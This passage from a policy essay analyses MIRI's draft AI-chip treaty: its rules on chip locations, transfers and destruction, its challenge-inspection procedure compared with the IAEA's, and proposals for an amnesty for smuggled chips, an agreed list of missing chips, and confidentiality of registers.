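MIRI's draft treaty has three rules for keeping the accounts in order once inspectors have them. The first limits where chips may be kept. Inspectors would have to be able to reach every site above the 16 H100e limit within about 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Centres with more than 10,000 H100e could mostly stay where they are. States would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100e into larger sites, and owners could keep using their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. With fewer sites, each count would take fewer visits and random visits would be more practical. Concentrating the chips would also show a rival which buildings to attack, and MIRI lists easier disablement among the advantages.

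The second rule would require 14 days' notice before any transfer of chips, at home or abroad. The treaty's technical body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. Tom's Hardware reported that in April 2026 the Malaysian landlord of some of Megaspeed's machines ended Megaspeed's contract and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity. That is enough for tens of thousands of chips. Under MIRI's rule, Megaspeed would have had to announce where any machines were going before they left.

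At the present growth of about 1.8% a week, two-week notices would cover about 3.6% of the world's chips at any moment, or about 700,000 H100e out of 20 million. Repairs would add to this paperwork. If 5% of chips failed each year, a site with 100,000 would send back about 14 a day, and waiting two weeks for permission each time would annoy honest operators while giving inspectors little information. An agreement could let operators report small repair swaps afterwards, with the serial numbers of the old and new chips.

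Under the third rule, a broken, surplus or retired chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. Owners could not destroy chips unsupervised, or sell parts from them without permission. The rule removes the most common excuse for a gap, because owners could no longer take a chip off the books by saying they threw it away. It would also give owners a reason to keep dead chips for inspectors to see, and MIRI suggests that governments buy these at a reduced price. The rule can't help account for chips that owners scrapped before the agreement.

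### From an anomaly to an inspection

When the IAEA finds a difference it can't explain, inspectors first treat it as a discrepancy and look for an innocent cause, such as a copying error or a late report. If they find none and a significant quantity or more is involved, it becomes a possible anomaly, and the agency asks the state to explain. If that fails, the agency can request a special inspection, which may include places its staff don't routinely inspect. The state has to agree to that access, but the agency's governing board can declare it essential and urgent, and can report a refusal to the UN Security Council. The agency requested a special inspection in North Korea, where about nine months passed between the first conflicting results and the board's decision to report the country.

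MIRI's draft compresses this.

| Stage | IAEA | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Usually no fixed deadline | Acknowledgement within 36 hours, clarification within 5 days |
| Visit outside the routine | Special inspection, which the state must accept or the board can demand | Challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours of the council's call |
| Who decides | Agency and governing board | Executive Council, by consensus |
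| If the matter stays unresolved | Report to the Security Council | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions or, as a last resort, force |

A site with 1,000 H100e would need 12 days for a run of 10²⁴ operations, longer than the six days from complaint to inspection. A site with 10,000 would need only 28 hours, so inspectors would already have to be at large sites.

The procedure's weak point is the vote, because the Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and either could block an inspection on its own territory by withholding consent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled the procedure, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. MIRI would leave both powers free to use their own intelligence services, but a veto would be as hard to interpret as any other refusal.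 The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country. If smuggled chips in China were spread over 450 sites of 1,000 H100e, as in the earlier estimate, inspectors would need more than 22 years to visit them all this way, so they would depend on the Chinese authorities to find most of the sites.

Five days is also too short to trace thousands of missing chips. A better procedure might give the state five days to hand over the missing serial numbers, with the last owner and location of each chip, and then a longer period to produce chips, contracts or destruction certificates. The length of that period could depend on how many chips were missing. For 13,000, the state should have to finish well before the chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

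### An amnesty for smuggled chips

An owner cannot give that kind of explanation if it would mean confessing to a crime. MIRI's draft has no amnesty, and its suggestion that governments buy chips from their owners would be expensive to carry out. At $31,000 each, the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025 would cost about $14 billion, and owners who had paid up to twice the maker's price might refuse to sell.

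A possible alternative is a limited amnesty. Owners would have the 120 days that MIRI allows for registration to list smuggled chips by serial number and move them to a declared site. In return, they could keep the chips and use them for permitted work, and the governments concerned would promise not to use the declarations as evidence. Owners who missed the deadline would lose any smuggled chips that inspectors found.

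The amnesty would improve the accounts in two countries at once. If the owner of the 72-chip rack in Shanghai declared it, China's register would gain 72 chips and Malaysia's shortfall would fall by 72. If owners declared 70% of the smuggled chips, about 200,000 H100e would remain undeclared, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000. That is enough for 15 runs of 10²⁶ in 90 days, so the amnesty could not replace a search. But it would make the search more informative, because an owner who had turned down a safe way to register would have fewer innocent reasons for hiding chips.

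One objection to an amnesty is that it rewards smugglers. A company that obeyed the law and went without H100s would see a rival become the legal owner of smuggled ones. If people expected the amnesty, smuggling might even increase in the months before it. Setting a cut-off date in the past would reduce that effect, and the makers' records would show when each chip was first sold, though not when it crossed a border. The amnesty could also bar prosecutors from using a declaration as evidence without giving immunity for the smuggling itself. American prosecutors could then still pursue a broker on evidence they had found elsewhere, as they did in the Supermicro case.

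The drawback of that compromise is that owners who depend on brokers for spare parts may stay silent if the brokers remain at risk. Complete immunity would produce more declarations but would weaken the deterrent effect of export controls more. I would accept the narrower version, because an agreement could come into force while export controls were still in place, and the same American officials would have to enforce both.

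### An agreed expected shortfall

Even after an amnesty, some chips would never turn up. Chips have no equivalent of sigma-MUF to show how large a gap is normal, but states could negotiate at the start how many missing chips to expect in each country, so that old smuggling and lost paperwork did not set off an alarm every year. MIRI's draft does not include such an allowance, which would carry an obvious risk.

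If the limit on unexplained losses applied separately to each year, a state could divert chips gradually without exceeding it. With a limit of 5,000 chips a year, it could accumulate 15,000 in three years without raising an alarm, enough for a large training run.

Chips, unlike plutonium, have serial numbers, so the states could agree on a closed list of particular missing chips instead of a number. Suppose Malaysia's first count finds 60,000 chips missing, and declarations in other countries then account for 40,000 of them. The other 20,000 go on the list. If the next count comes up 20,300 short, inspectors check that 20,000 of the missing serial numbers are on the list and investigate the other 300. Malaysia cannot use the list to cover new losses, and if a listed chip appears anywhere, its holder has to explain where it has been.

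The list would not stop a state from hiding chips before the first count and reporting them as lost. Inspectors would therefore have to treat a long list as a risk. If it contained 20,000 chips, they could demand more frequent visits and more access to electricity records until the number fell. States would also haggle, since each would want a more generous list than its rival's. Opponents of an agreement could fairly call the list a catalogue of chips that nobody can find. But the chips would be missing anyway, and without the list every yearly count would revive the same dispute.

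### Who sees the lists

Registers, location signals and amnesty declarations all reveal information that owners want to keep private. For example, a full register would show which military sites hold AI chips.

MIRI's draft requires inspectors to protect commercial and military secrets, and allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. It also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Each government needs the raw data to check the other for itself, but an amnesty would be hard to keep confidential under that clause, because the names of Chinese owners would go to the United States, whose export laws they had broken.

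One solution would be to give the two governments each chip's serial number, model and site, while the technical body kept the owners' names and released them only in a dispute. American officials could still trace a chip to its first buyer through the maker's sales records, so the promise not to prosecute on the basis of a declaration would have to cover that search as well. For military sites, the body might disclose only the total number of chips and let inspectors pick a few serial numbers at random to check.

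Location checks also depend on who runs the landmark servers. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to Nvidia, although Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive the location of every customer's chips. China would be unlikely to let an American company track the chips in its data centres, and the United States would object to a Chinese company doing the same. Tang and Tran warn that each extra layer of monitoring on American chips gives Beijing another reason to switch to Chinese ones. Joint control of the landmarks would be the natural solution in an agreement. If the two governments could not agree on that, location checks would work best in third countries such as Malaysia, where most of the known diversion routes begin.
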